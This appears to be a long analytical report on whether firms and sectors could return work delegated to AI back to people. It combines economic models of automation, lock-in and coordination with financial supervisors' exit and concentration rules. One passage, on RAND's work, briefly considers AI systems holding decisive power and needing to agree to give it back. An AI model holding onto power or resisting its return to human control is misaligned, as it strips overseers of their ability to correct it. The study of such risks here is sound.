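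Suppose the sector has ten firms and the other numbers stay the same. Each firm left to itself automates 66.5% of its tasks, and the cooperative rate is still 35%. The gains from automation, as a percentage of a firm's original wage bill, are:

| What the ten firms do | Gain to each firm |
|---|---|
| All automate 66.5% | 1.2 |
| All keep to 35% | 6.1 |
| Nine keep to 35% and one automates 66.5% | 11.1 for the one that breaks the agreement |

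An agreement among only some of the firms achieves less. If five of the ten joined, their best joint choice would be 52.5%, and they would gain 2.1 each. The five outsiders would gain 3.6 each without giving anything up, so every member would rather be an outsider.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot see how much of a rival's work AI does, so they could not write an enforceable contract about it. But their case against agreements also depends on firms playing the game only once. Suppose the ten firms faced the same choice every year, could see one another's automation, and would all give up restraint permanently if any firm broke the agreement. A firm that broke it would gain 5.0 in the first year and lose 5.0 in every later year. A firm would keep to the agreement if it valued a dollar of next year's profit at more than 50 cents today.

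Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reject this escape because cheating is hard to detect among many firms, and because automation is largely irreversible, so punishment cannot undo it. The first reason is persuasive. The second is less so, because the other firms would punish the cheat by automating more themselves, which irreversibility would not prevent.

A tax on each automated task changes the choice directly. The right amount is the part of the loss that falls on rivals:

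tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With ten firms, the tax is 31.5% of the wage, and each firm then chooses 35% automation in its own interest. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not have this effect, because neither changes whether automating one more task is profitable. A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival cannot see.

Firms might still oppose the tax. Each would pay 11.0% of its original wage bill for a gain of 6.1%, so it would be worse off than in the trap unless the government returned most of the money. The government could instead spend the money on retraining, which would raise η and reduce the tax needed later. If only one country imposed the tax, the automation might also move abroad.

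The model includes no cost for reversing automation. If the tax arrived after firms had automated 66.5% of their tasks, they would drop to 35% at once, which implicitly assumes that they could replace the laid-off workers immediately. Over-automation therefore persists in this model even though it is reversible, and it would end as soon as the incentives changed. A single firm that returned to 35% while the others stayed at 66.5% would also have no switching cost, but it would lose 5.0% of its original wage bill every year.

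The timing of the tax would matter if firms had to pay to go back. Suppose that each task handed back to a person cost the firm an extra 0.1 a year, for instance in retraining. The same tax would then reduce automation only to 45%, and the government would have to raise it to 0.415 to reach 35%. If the tax had been in place before the firms automated, 0.315 would have been enough.

### "Irreversible" because nobody has a reason to return

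The "Irreversibility of Automation" result in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* assumes that switching costs are negligible, so it describes a lasting preference for AI. In the paper's model, an organisation gives each task to a human or an AI, whichever has the lower risk-adjusted cost, meaning the direct cost plus a penalty for errors, legal exposure and damage to reputation.

Suppose a loan officer costs 100 per batch of applications, including the risk penalty. An AI system costs 60 plus a risk penalty of 30, for a total of 90, so it gets the work. If a new liability rule raised the AI's penalty to 45, its total would rise to 105 and the officer would get the work back immediately. The paper allows for this, stating that "irreversibility is not absolute", but elsewhere it calls the change that AI brings to organisations "directional and irreversible".

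Now suppose that going back cost the equivalent of 20 per batch. The bank would keep the AI until the AI's cost passed 120. Between 100 and 120, the bank would choose a loan officer if it were starting afresh, but the cost of changing would keep it with the AI. The bank's past decision would affect its choice only in that range.

The model covers one organisation, but it assumes that users of an AI system share the cost of training it, which could affect a joint return. If training costs $1 million, each user's share is $100 with 10,000 users and $200 with 5,000. According to the paper, this sharing should speed up adoption across an industry. It might also speed up a return, since each organisation that stopped using the system would raise the cost for the rest. A supplier that had already paid for the training could prevent this by cutting its price.

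### How fast to adopt when going back may fail

The possibility of getting stuck can be a reason to adopt AI slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, calculate the best pace for an economy with many sectors. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If the harm appears, every sector would do better to go back, but each one that uses the new technology finds itself unable to with probability η. A sector should adopt the new technology only if

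extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, and λ is the rate at which the harm would appear if it exists. The loss includes all future damage and the output that the old technology would have produced, minus the new technology's output. As years pass without harm, μ falls and more sectors should adopt the new technology.

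If every sector could go back, η would be zero and so would the right-hand side. Each sector should then adopt as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one, however dangerous it might be, because people would abandon it the moment the harm appeared. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, η is 50%, the initial chance of harm is 20%, and the harm would take 20 years on average to appear. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's output grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's. It should take almost 60 years if the difference is 1.8 points, because a more capable technology also does more damage.

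Solving the slower-growth example for other values of η shows how much depends on it:

| Chance that a sector cannot go back | Years until every sector should have adopted |
|---|---|
| 0% | Almost none |
| 10% | 22 |
| 50% | 43 |
| 100% | 53 |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, even a 10% chance of being unable to go back justifies two decades of caution, partly because the damage would be permanent. The exact figures depend on guesses about the harm, which they stress are very uncertain.

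Firms would adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. As in the layoff model, the remedy is a tax on using the technology, but the reason for it is different. The tax is proportional to η. At the start of the slower-growth example, in a sector where the damage to others would equal the sector's whole output, the tax would be about 36% of output if η were 50% and 7% if η were 10%. If every sector could go back, no tax would be needed, since firms are assumed to bear enough of the damage to stop using the technology on their own. The layoff tax has no such term, and a government would need it even if every firm could rehire its staff immediately.

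Acemoglu and Lensman treat η as a given number, and one sector's chance of getting stuck does not depend on how many others have adopted. Their example of a use that may be impossible to roll back is language models in secondary schools. Treating sectors as independent may be reasonable for schools and shipping companies, which need different staff, but it is less reasonable for banks and insurers that would all want the same experienced underwriters. If each adopter made it harder for the others to return, adoption would do harm that their calculation omits, and the best pace of adoption would probably be slower.

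Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that society learns about harm by waiting. If people discover harm only by using AI, they learn nothing by delaying. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering an existing harm equals the share of AI adopted in the first period.

For illustration, let full adoption bring a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Let the second period count for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25%. With learning, the best choices are:

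| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if people can go back | Best first-period adoption if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 100% | 42% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% |

At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is safe. The 70% chance that it is safe is worth 0.63 in the second period, and if it is not, people stop using it. When they cannot stop, learning that AI is harmful does not help them. The same beliefs about danger can therefore justify adopting AI everywhere or nowhere, depending only on whether people can go back.

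Which account of learning is better depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can find a faulty medical device, but Gans points out that they can miss effects that arise only when many people change their behaviour, and argues for earlier adoption on that basis. The loss of reversal capacity is such an effect, and a trial at a few banks would miss it. But adopting AI everywhere to find out could itself cause the loss, because the officers would leave during the experiment. The case for learning by adoption is therefore weak for this harm unless some banks keep their officers.

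Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, leaves the reason for irreversibility "unmodelled". Adoption in Gans's model is a single number for the whole of society, so the model cannot represent a case in which any one bank could go back on its own but all of them together could not.

### Who has the power to decide on a return

Moon and Boudreaux approach the subject with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures of people's influence: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

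Take a bank's loan committee with five members who decide by majority. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions:

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so their size alone would show no change. Their composition shows that once AI systems hold three seats, the remaining people cannot win a vote by themselves even if they all agree.

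People can lose influence in this model when they leave decision-making roles, as they do here, or when AI systems join them in those roles. They can also lose it through agenda control, where AI chooses which options they see. For example, if software rejected most applications before the committee met, the five human members could hold every vote but have little left to decide.

The model has a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. At the bank, this could be one AI system whose approval settles every loan. This structure alone does not make going back impossible. A family bank whose owner makes every decision has the same structure, and the owner could appoint a committee at any time.

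In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave that state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. Only the first reason concerns who is decisive. Missing skills are a shortage of reversal resources and the cost of removal is a switching cost, and a society could face both while people still held every vote.

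Moon and Boudreaux's advice to benchmark reversibility is therefore a useful addition to their three measures. They recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation needed to do so. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests watching trends such as how often people override AI recommendations. A falling rate would be hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean that people had stopped thinking or that the AI had improved.

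The benchmark applies to each organisation separately, so a hundred lenders could each pass it by naming the same ten retired loan officers as their reserve. Decisive power is also limited to a single organisation, so a bank's board has none over brokers or investors. But the 41 lenders in the coordination example could make a joint return worthwhile for themselves without any authority over the other 59.

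### Lock-in when careful users follow the crowd

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* combines an externality with a network effect. In its model, users either check AI's work where necessary or accept it with little scrutiny. This choice is a prisoner's dilemma in which each user gains by not checking. The paper also describes "delegation lock-in", in which careful users stop checking because they cannot keep up with a faster majority.

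Its equation for the value of AI to a user, P(n)/C + r·n, does not always produce lock-in. Suppose the success rate P falls by a fixed amount a with each new adopter. Each adopter then changes the value of AI to the others by

r − a/C

If r is 0.3, C is 2 and a is 0.4, this is +0.1, so adoption encourages more adoption. If a is 0.8, it is −0.1, so AI becomes less attractive as it spreads, and some people may stop using it without any agreement or rule. Lock-in occurs only if the benefit of doing what others do outweighs the harm from their errors, and the paper contains no measurements of either.

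The equation also has no term for the cost of leaving. The paper discusses switching costs in words, using the example of a user who wants to move from an integrated set of cloud services to separate, more private ones. This example involves a change of supplier, so it offers little evidence about returning work to people.

According to the paper, lock-in could end if undetected errors spread so far that nobody could tell good work from bad, or if disclosure rules, audits and penalties made careful use worthwhile. A lasting minority of users who keep checking could also prevent complete lock-in. These users would be valuable in a return because they would still know how to judge the work.

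### When coordination keeps AI out

In health care, the same kind of dependence can limit the adoption of AI. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who can reject an AI tool, use it for their own convenience, or reorganise their work around it. The main example is software that transcribes consultations. A doctor can easily use it to save time on notes, but using that time to see more patients requires changes to the booking system and to administrative staff's work. These changes happen only if enough doctors reorganise.

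Reorganising pays better than partial use if

doctor's share of the joint benefit > extra cost of reorganising + convenience given up

Suppose that partial use is worth 2 to each doctor. A doctor who reorganises alone ends up at about −3, because the clinic still runs on the old timetable. If everyone reorganises, each gets 6.8. Let the joint benefit rise steeply around a threshold that the clinic reaches when half the doctors have reorganised. Below half, doctors drift back to partial use, and above half, the rest follow. (The payoffs are invented, and the curve is a standard S-shape.)

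Trust between doctors and their hospital matters too. These figures assume that each doctor receives half of the joint benefit. If doctors expected to receive only a quarter, reorganising would not be worthwhile for them even if they all did it. Ercole therefore recommends building trust before requiring adoption, and working with whole teams.

Ercole treats partial adoption as a failure because it prevents the larger benefit of full reorganisation. But partial adoption also keeps the old timetable, staff roles and habits in place, which would make it easier to go back if the tool proved harmful. Whether partial adoption is a loss or a form of insurance depends on how good the fully reorganised clinic would be, and the model assumes it would be better.

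The model also includes what Ercole calls a cost ratchet. As long as enough doctors have reorganised, the cost of working in the new way falls as the clinic adjusts and people forget the old routines. That cost does not rise again if the clinic goes back to the old way. Ercole presents this as a benefit, since even a failed attempt makes the next one easier.

The ratchet has another consequence, which Ercole does not draw out. As the new way becomes cheaper, more doctors have to abandon it together before a return will last. In the example above, let the cost of reorganising start at 5 and fall by about 39% a year:

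| Time since the clinic reorganised | Share of doctors who must go back together |
|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 5 years | 89% |

In this calculation, each doctor's own switching cost stays at zero. The collective switching cost rises over time only because working the same way as the rest of the clinic becomes more advantageous.

The zero is doubtful because the model lets Ercole's doctors resume their old routines immediately and without penalty, even after forgetting them. In the model, forgetting makes the new way easier to adopt but doesn't make the old way harder to recover. A model of going back would need both effects, and the obstacle would then be larger than the table shows.

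### What each model assumes

| Model | Who can go back | Cost of going back | How others affect a member's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Every firm, at once | None | Rivals' layoffs reduce its sales but not its ability to return |
| *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* | The one organisation in the model | Negligible | Only through shared AI training costs |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Each sector, with a fixed probability | None for some sectors, prohibitive for the rest | Not at all |
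| Gans | Everyone or no one | None or prohibitive | Society makes a single choice |
| Moon and Boudreaux | Whoever holds decisive power | Not part of the three measures | Others' votes can block a decision to return |
| *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* | Users, if errors or new rules change what pays | Discussed in words but absent from the equation | Doing what others do has a benefit, but their errors spread |
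| Ercole | Any doctor | None, even after doctors forget the old routines | A return lasts only if enough doctors join it |

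## How should a model represent the reversal capacity of a whole system?

Models of skill loss and models of competition each contain part of what a banking supervisor would need to know before returning a sector's lending decisions from AI to people. A model of system-level reversal capacity has to combine them, and to separate what each organisation pays to return from the obstacles that other organisations create. The following specification combines parts from the literature in a new way. Nobody has fitted it to data, so the numbers in its examples are illustrative.

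### Five inputs

Let h be the share of organisations that have already returned to human work. An organisation's yearly gain from working with people instead of AI is then

G = a + b(h) − s + p

Here a is the gain if no other organisation has returned, and it is usually negative. Complementarity, b(h), is the amount that other organisations add to the gain by returning. The firm-level switching cost, spread over the years, is s, and p is any penalty on using AI. An organisation keeps working with people as long as G is above zero.

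When s and p are zero, the formula reproduces both earlier examples of 100 lending firms. In the coordination example, a is −4 and b is 10h. In the externality example, a is −2 and b is zero.

The third input is a dependency map, which lists, for each organisation, the partners that must return before its own return can last. The map is useful when particular partners matter, because the share of organisations that have returned doesn't show which ones have. A lender may not care how many small rivals have gone back to loan officers, but care a great deal whether its main broker accepts loan officers' decisions.

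The fourth input is the stock of reversal resources, such as trained people who are free to take a post. If K is this year's stock, next year's is

(1 − δ)K + T − U

where δ is the share who retire, forget or leave, T is the number of newly trained people, and U is the number who take up posts. T may itself depend on K, because experienced staff do the teaching, and a stock that falls below a threshold like the one in Battu's model may never recover. Battu also shows why the stock may run low in the first place: part of its value goes to others, so organisations that consider only their own benefit use more AI than is best for society.

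The last input is a list of coordinating powers. It records which organisations each supervisor, legislature, trade association or large customer can bind, what penalty or payment each can impose, and how soon. Unlike Moon and Boudreaux's decisive coalitions, the list covers power over separate organisations.

The terms for switching costs and complementarity come from the network economics that Farrell and Klemperer survey, and the stock comes from models like Battu's. This model adds the map and the list of powers, and calculates the results from all five inputs together.

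### Four outputs

The model should produce four results, because a single score for reversibility would hide which remedy could work:

- The critical coalition shows how large the first joint return must be.
- The largest group that must move at once shows how much coordination the hardest step requires.
- The time to return runs until the last organisation has gone back, and includes any wait for trained people.
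- The penalty needed to stay returned is the smallest p that keeps G above zero for every organisation once all have returned. It is zero in the coordination example but not in the externality example.

The size of the critical coalition is very sensitive to complementarity (b). The coalition has 41 members when b is 10h, but 67 when b is 6h and 29 when b is 14h. If b is 4h or less, no group of any size can hold together without a penalty. An error in measuring b could therefore lead a supervisor to organise a voluntary agreement that was bound to fail.

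The inputs also change while the sector prepares. Suppose AI improves so that a falls by 0.5 each year in the coordination example. The critical coalition would grow from 41 firms to 66 after five years, and after twelve years no group would be large enough. A twelve-year training programme would therefore deliver the staff too late for firms to return without a penalty.

### The radius of an equilibrium

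Game theory has a measure closely related to the critical coalition, called the "radius". Ellison (2000) introduced it in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability ...* to study how social conventions change. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, restates it as the smallest number of "mutations" that take a population out of an equilibrium's basin of attraction. A mutation is a choice that a member makes by mistake or as an experiment, even though another choice has a higher payoff. The basin of attraction is the set of situations from which the population returns to the equilibrium if each member keeps choosing whatever currently has the highest payoff.

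Suppose that firms choose the group's existing arrangement when both ways of working pay the same. In the coordination example, the all-AI state then has a radius of 41, which is also the size of the critical coalition. The all-human state has a radius of 61, because AI pays better only when it runs more than 60 firms.

According to Ellison's theorem, if mutations are rare and a state's radius is larger than the number of mutations it takes to reach that state from any other, the population will spend almost all its time there in the very long run. Human work has a radius of 61 and takes at most 41 mutations to reach, so the lenders would eventually settle on it. But that can take far too long to matter. Norman recounts that economists soon criticised such models for their waiting times, and *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes that random errors can take "incredibly long" to move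 a population between stable states.

A calculation shows how long. Suppose that each year every firm has a 10% chance of trying human work regardless of profit, and goes back to AI the next year unless enough others have tried it too. A higher price for AI reduces the radius, and with it the wait:

| Yearly increase in the price of AI | Radius of the all-AI state | Average wait for enough firms to try human work in the same year |
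|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | About 2 quadrillion years |
| 2 | 21 | About 1,200 years |
| 3 | 11 | Between 2 and 3 years |

The radius is therefore useful for measuring how much coordination a return requires, not for predicting that the return will happen by itself. Scattered experiments might be enough at a radius of 11, but at 41 somebody has to organise the move.

Ellison's second main finding is that change is much faster when it can happen in small steps, each ending in a fairly stable position. Suppose each lender's earnings depended only on the ten lenders in its own region. Five lenders switching back would then be enough to bring the rest of their region back, and all ten regions would return in about 1,800 years on average, instead of 2 quadrillion years. That is still far too slow without coordination, but a supervisor could organise five lenders at a time, provided each region could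 hold its position while the others still used AI.

The radius leaves out how much each firm loses by moving. If every payoff in the coordination example were a tenth as large, the radius would still be 41, but a firm that moved alone would lose 0.4 a year instead of 4. In Norman's paper, the chance of a mutation depends on what the member stands to lose. The equilibrium with the smaller basin may then be harder to leave, because each step out of it is less likely. A model of reversal should report the first movers' losses as well as the number of firms. It should also count firms that share an owner as a single decision-maker, since they can move together without an agreement.

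A population can leave the all-AI state without returning fully, because it can settle at another equilibrium in which only some organisations have reversed their delegation. The model needs the dependency map to find these equilibria.

### An auditor, an insurer, a hospital and a pharmacy

Suppose four organisations have delegated their paperwork and decisions to AI, and all now want to return them to people. An organisation that switches back would gain 1 unit a year if every partner it needs has also switched back, and lose 3 units a year if any of them has not.

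| Organisation | Partners it needs | Reason | Position in the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | None | It can check records by hand whatever its clients do | First |
| Insurer | Auditor and hospital | Its accounts need approval, and its staff need files they can read | Second, with the hospital |
| Hospital | Insurer | Somebody has to accept and pay its handwritten claims | Second, with the insurer |
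| Pharmacy | Insurer | It needs a person to approve prescriptions by telephone | Last |

Every organisation whose needs are already met returns first, which here means only the auditor. When no other organisation can return alone, the next to return is the smallest group whose members supply what the others in it still lack. Here that group is the insurer and the hospital, which lack only each other. The pharmacy then has what it needs and can return.

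At the start, the critical coalition is the auditor alone, because its return lasts whatever the others do. The size of that coalition would be a misleading measure of the whole system's capacity to reverse. The largest group that must move at once has two organisations, and the smallest lasting return that includes the hospital takes three. No penalty is needed to keep the four organisations from delegating again once all have returned, because each then gains 1 a year.

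One additional link can make the problem much harder. If the auditor needed pharmacy records that people could check, the four organisations would form a single loop and all have to return at the same time. Removing a link can help just as much. If software converted the hospital's machine-made files into documents that the insurer's staff could read, the insurer would need only the auditor. It could then return before the hospital, and no two organisations would have to return together. The average number of links per organisation changes little in either case, so it would not reveal the difference.

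The map also shows where a coordinating power would be useful. Once the auditor has returned, a regulator that can bind only the insurer could order it to return before the hospital. The hospital would then have all it needs and would follow. If the hospital took six months to follow, the insurer would lose 1.5, which the regulator could repay. Authority over the hospital would work equally well, but authority over the pharmacy would achieve nothing, because neither the hospital nor the insurer needs the pharmacy.

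A shortage of trained staff makes the pair's problem worse. Suppose the auditor and the pharmacy each need 10 trained people, the insurer needs 60 and the hospital needs 40, but only 50 are available and training adds 20 a year. The auditor hires 10, and the other 40 wait for posts. The insurer and the hospital need 100 between them, so 60 more people must be trained, which takes three years if nobody leaves. The pharmacy can return a year after that.

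But if a fifth of those waiting leave every year, the pool approaches 100 without reaching it, so the pair can never return together. The conversion software would solve this problem too. If people stay once they have a post, the insurer could hire its 60 people in the second year, the pharmacy could return in the third and the hospital in the fifth. A model has to include both coordination and training to show that changing one file format could make the return possible.

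Real dependencies are less absolute. An insurer might accept some handwritten claims and reject others, as many American insurers did during the Change Healthcare outage. The map could record this by giving each link a cost instead of a yes or no. The best order would then be harder to find, but a regulator would learn which links were worth paying to change.

### Two tests for any model

A model may show that a sector cannot reverse its delegation to AI without showing whether each firm faces the obstacle individually or the firms face it as a group. Two changes to the model's assumptions can reveal which is the case.

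The first test is to set every firm's switching cost to zero and see whether the all-AI state persists. If it disappears, only the firms' own switching costs were sustaining it, and a large enough subsidy to each firm would end it. If it persists, something other than those costs is sustaining it.

The second test is to restore the switching costs and remove complementarity, so that a firm's gain from returning no longer depends on how many others have returned. This means fixing b at the value it has when every other firm has returned, because the test is meant to show what a firm would do if it could count on the others returning. Setting b to zero would instead treat each firm as if all the others still used AI. The all-AI state would then seem to persist without complementarity, even though the test had kept complementarity's worst effect.

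| Case | Without switching costs | Without complementarity | What holds the all-AI state in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination example, s = 1 | Persists | Disappears | Each firm's dependence on the others |
| Externality example, s = 1 | Persists | Persists | AI pays each firm more whatever the others do |
| Lambiotte's model, with a benefit from AI of 0.6 | Disappears | Persists | Each person's lost skill |
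| a = 1, b = 2h, s = 1.5 | Disappears | Disappears | Both obstacles together, since neither is enough alone |

In the last case, a firm returning alone would lose 0.5 a year. A subsidy slightly above that would bring firms back one after another. An agreement among slightly more than a quarter of the firms would also bring them back, even if nobody paid their switching costs. A supervisor could choose the cheaper option.

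When the all-AI state persists in both tests, the model also needs to compare the group's total earnings with and without AI to determine why each firm earns more by using it. AI may simply be better, or its use may harm others, as in the externality example, where total earnings are lower under AI. A full comparison would also include borrowers and former staff, whose gains and losses do not appear in firms' earnings.

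Neither test detects a shortage of staff. In the earlier example of scarce loan officers, no equilibrium prevents the lenders from reversing, yet the last of them would wait nine years. Running the model again with unlimited trained staff would show how much of the delay comes from training.

### What financial supervisors already ask

Finance is a good source of measurements because its supervisors already ask both how one firm would leave a supplier and what would happen if a supplier failed many firms at once. Their rules cover technology suppliers in general, including the cloud companies whose computers run much of today's AI. The rules show how regulators could collect similar information about returning work to people, although moving to another supplier is not itself reversal.

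The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), or DORA, sets detailed exit requirements for individual financial firms. A firm that relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business, breaching regulations or harming the service to its clients. Its exit plans must identify alternatives and show how it would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them back in-house. The firm must test the plans sufficiently and review them periodically, and its contract must provide a transition period during which the old supplier continues the service. All but the smallest firms also need a strategy for managing their technology suppliers as a whole.

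The "in-house" option is the closest the requirement comes to reversal, but a bank could meet it by running a different AI model on its own computers, with no loan officer involved. Each plan also covers only one bank. Before signing a contract for a critical service, a firm has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether too many of its own services depend on it, but not how many other firms would leave at the same time. Fifty banks could therefore each have a sound plan to move to the same second supplier, even if that supplier had room for only five of them.

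DORA deals with the wider system by letting the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical. They consider how many firms depend on a supplier, the value of those firms' assets and how many systemically important banks are among them. They also count reliance through subcontractors, which a bank might not notice in its own contracts. They assess how easily firms could replace the supplier, including the money, time and other resources migration would take. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, says the authorities are particularly interested in services that other suppliers could provide only with great difficulty or not at all. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, according to RiskTemplate (2026).

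The criterion on migration comes closest to the question of collective exit, but the regulation does not say how many firms the authorities should assume are migrating at once. That number could make a large difference. One bank may need a supplier's specialists for three months, and if a hundred banks migrate together, they may have to queue for the same specialists. DORA also requires a yearly collective assessment of the findings from oversight of critical suppliers, which would be a natural place to examine the question.

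Britain's regime for "critical third parties" started later. Regulators began overseeing the first four, the cloud and technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). None of them is mainly a developer of AI models. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains that the failure of such a supplier could affect many firms at once. British and EU regulators have also agreed to cooperate on oversight.

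The British rules, which the Bank of England (2024) explains in a supervisory statement, place duties on the suppliers themselves. Within a year of designation, a supplier must map the people, technology and other companies that each important service depends on. The map may include AI models. The supplier must also prepare for the service to end for any reason, including its own insolvency, and help transfer the service to another company or to the client.

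The British rules cover events that would make all of a supplier's clients leave together, such as insolvency. But the supplier's duty is to make each client's departure orderly, and it need not show that its competitors could take all the clients. Another provision comes closer to measuring capacity. When a supplier decides how much disruption is tolerable, it should consider whether its backup sites could cope with a sudden rise in demand. A regulator could also ask whether rival suppliers could cope with such a rise, or whether enough people could do the work by hand.

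### What joint exercises test

Each British supplier must also simulate a serious incident with a representative sample of its client firms, within a year of designation and at least every two years after that. The first four suppliers have until about July 2027 to run their first exercise. During the exercise, the clients judge whether the supplier gives them timely information and support. Clients do not have to take part, although the Bank of England says the exercises need a critical mass of firms to be effective.

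These exercises test how the supplier and its clients communicate during an incident, rather than whether the clients could all leave. A supplier could base one on an incident from which it never recovers, since under the rules this is a possible reason for ending a service. But a sample of clients attending a meeting would not take up any rival's capacity. To test that capacity, many firms would have to move some real work to their alternatives on the same day.

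In its December 2023 toolkit on outside suppliers, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, accepts that individual firms may be unable to manage system-wide risks with their own tools (FSB, 2023). The FSB also considers exit plans an unlikely remedy for a sudden, severe disruption, because many take a long time to carry out. It suggests that suppliers test their continuity plans with client firms, individually or collectively, where feasible. In its announcement of the toolkit, the FSB also mentions resilience tests and exercises across borders (FSB, 2023).

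None of the exit, concentration and exercise rules described here requires many firms to leave the same supplier at once as a test, let alone to return the work to people. This is understandable, because a live test could disrupt payments or lending, and supervisors wrote the rules mainly to keep services running.

### What supervisors know about AI

Supervisors know much less about reliance on AI than about reliance on cloud companies. An October 2025 FSB report found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace their AI services. Fewer than half of the authorities that answered its survey collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Authorities also had trouble comparing firms' answers, because a firm that adapts a model it bought may report it as its own or as the supplier's.

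In British surveys described in the same report, outside companies supplied 33% of AI uses in financial services in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. Over the same period, the three most-named model suppliers' share of all the suppliers that firms named rose from 18% to 44%. Firms rated only about 16% of the uses supplied by outsiders as highly material, so few would have been hard to do without at the time. These figures are two years old and AI has improved greatly since, so they are a poor guide to present dependence.

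The FSB proposes indicators that authorities could collect, such as the number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier. It suggests judging how replaceable a service is by using public rankings to compare the cost and performance of competing models. A ranking can show that another model is good enough, but not whether its supplier has the computing capacity to serve every bank at once. Rankings also don't cover human alternatives, which are more important to measure because, as the FSB observes, firms often have to choose between bought-in models and no generative AI at all.

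One proposed indicator measures how far firms let AI systems decide without a person, and a supervisor could use it to find where reversal might matter. But the indicators of AI adoption and dependence on suppliers do not include the number of people who could still do the work unaided. For example, one tracks job advertisements for AI skills, and a bank could score highly on it even as its last loan officers retired.

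### The missing measurements

For the five inputs, the gaps look like this:

| Input | What supervisors can already obtain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-level switching cost | Exit plans for technology suppliers | The cost and time of returning the work to people |
| Complementarity | Little | How the gain from returning changes as others return |
| Dependency map | Registers of technology contracts and suppliers' maps | Which customers, brokers and investors would accept human work |
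| Reversal resources | Firms' own staff records | The number of different people who can still do the work, and how fast others could learn |
| Coordinating powers | Laws and contracts | A list of who can bind which organisations, and how quickly |

The least obvious gap is the map of which organisations depend on each other. DORA makes firms keep a register of their contracts for technology services, so supervisors can trace how banks depend on a cloud company. But in the example of the four organisations, the important links are between the users of AI. The hospital needs the insurer to accept its paperwork, regardless of who supplies either of them with AI, and a register of technology contracts would not contain that link. Supervisors could add it by asking each firm which partners would refuse its work if a person did it, and whether those partners would object to the format, the delay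 or the lack of a machine-made record.

The simplest improvement for reversal resources is to count people across the sector instead of adding up firms' answers. A shared register with one entry per person would show when several banks rely on the same retired officers, although it would need privacy safeguards. The supervisor would also have to test the current skill of a sample of the officers.

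Complementarity is the hardest input to measure, since nobody can observe how a bank would fare in a sector that had returned to human work. Researchers could start with a survey of banks modelled on Bursztyn and colleagues' study of students, adding questions about returning alongside a tenth of a bank's rivals and alongside half of them. Banks might exaggerate if they expected their answers to affect a subsidy or an order. Researchers could check the answers against loan applications from before and after a few lenders changed their methods, but only for small changes in h.

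A joint exercise could fill several gaps at once. For one week, ten banks could each have people decide the same share of new loan applications, while the banks' main brokers and investors handled the resulting files. The exercise would show how many applications an officer can now decide in a day, which partners reject the files, and whether two banks are counting on the same person. It would be cheaper and safer than a full return because AI would still handle the other applications. But customers may tolerate a slow answer for a week and leave if the delay becomes permanent, so the exercise would measure capacity better than complementarity. Banks could also prepare for an announced date by borrowing staff from elsewhere, so a supervisor testing what the sector could do in an emergency would have to start the exercise without warning.
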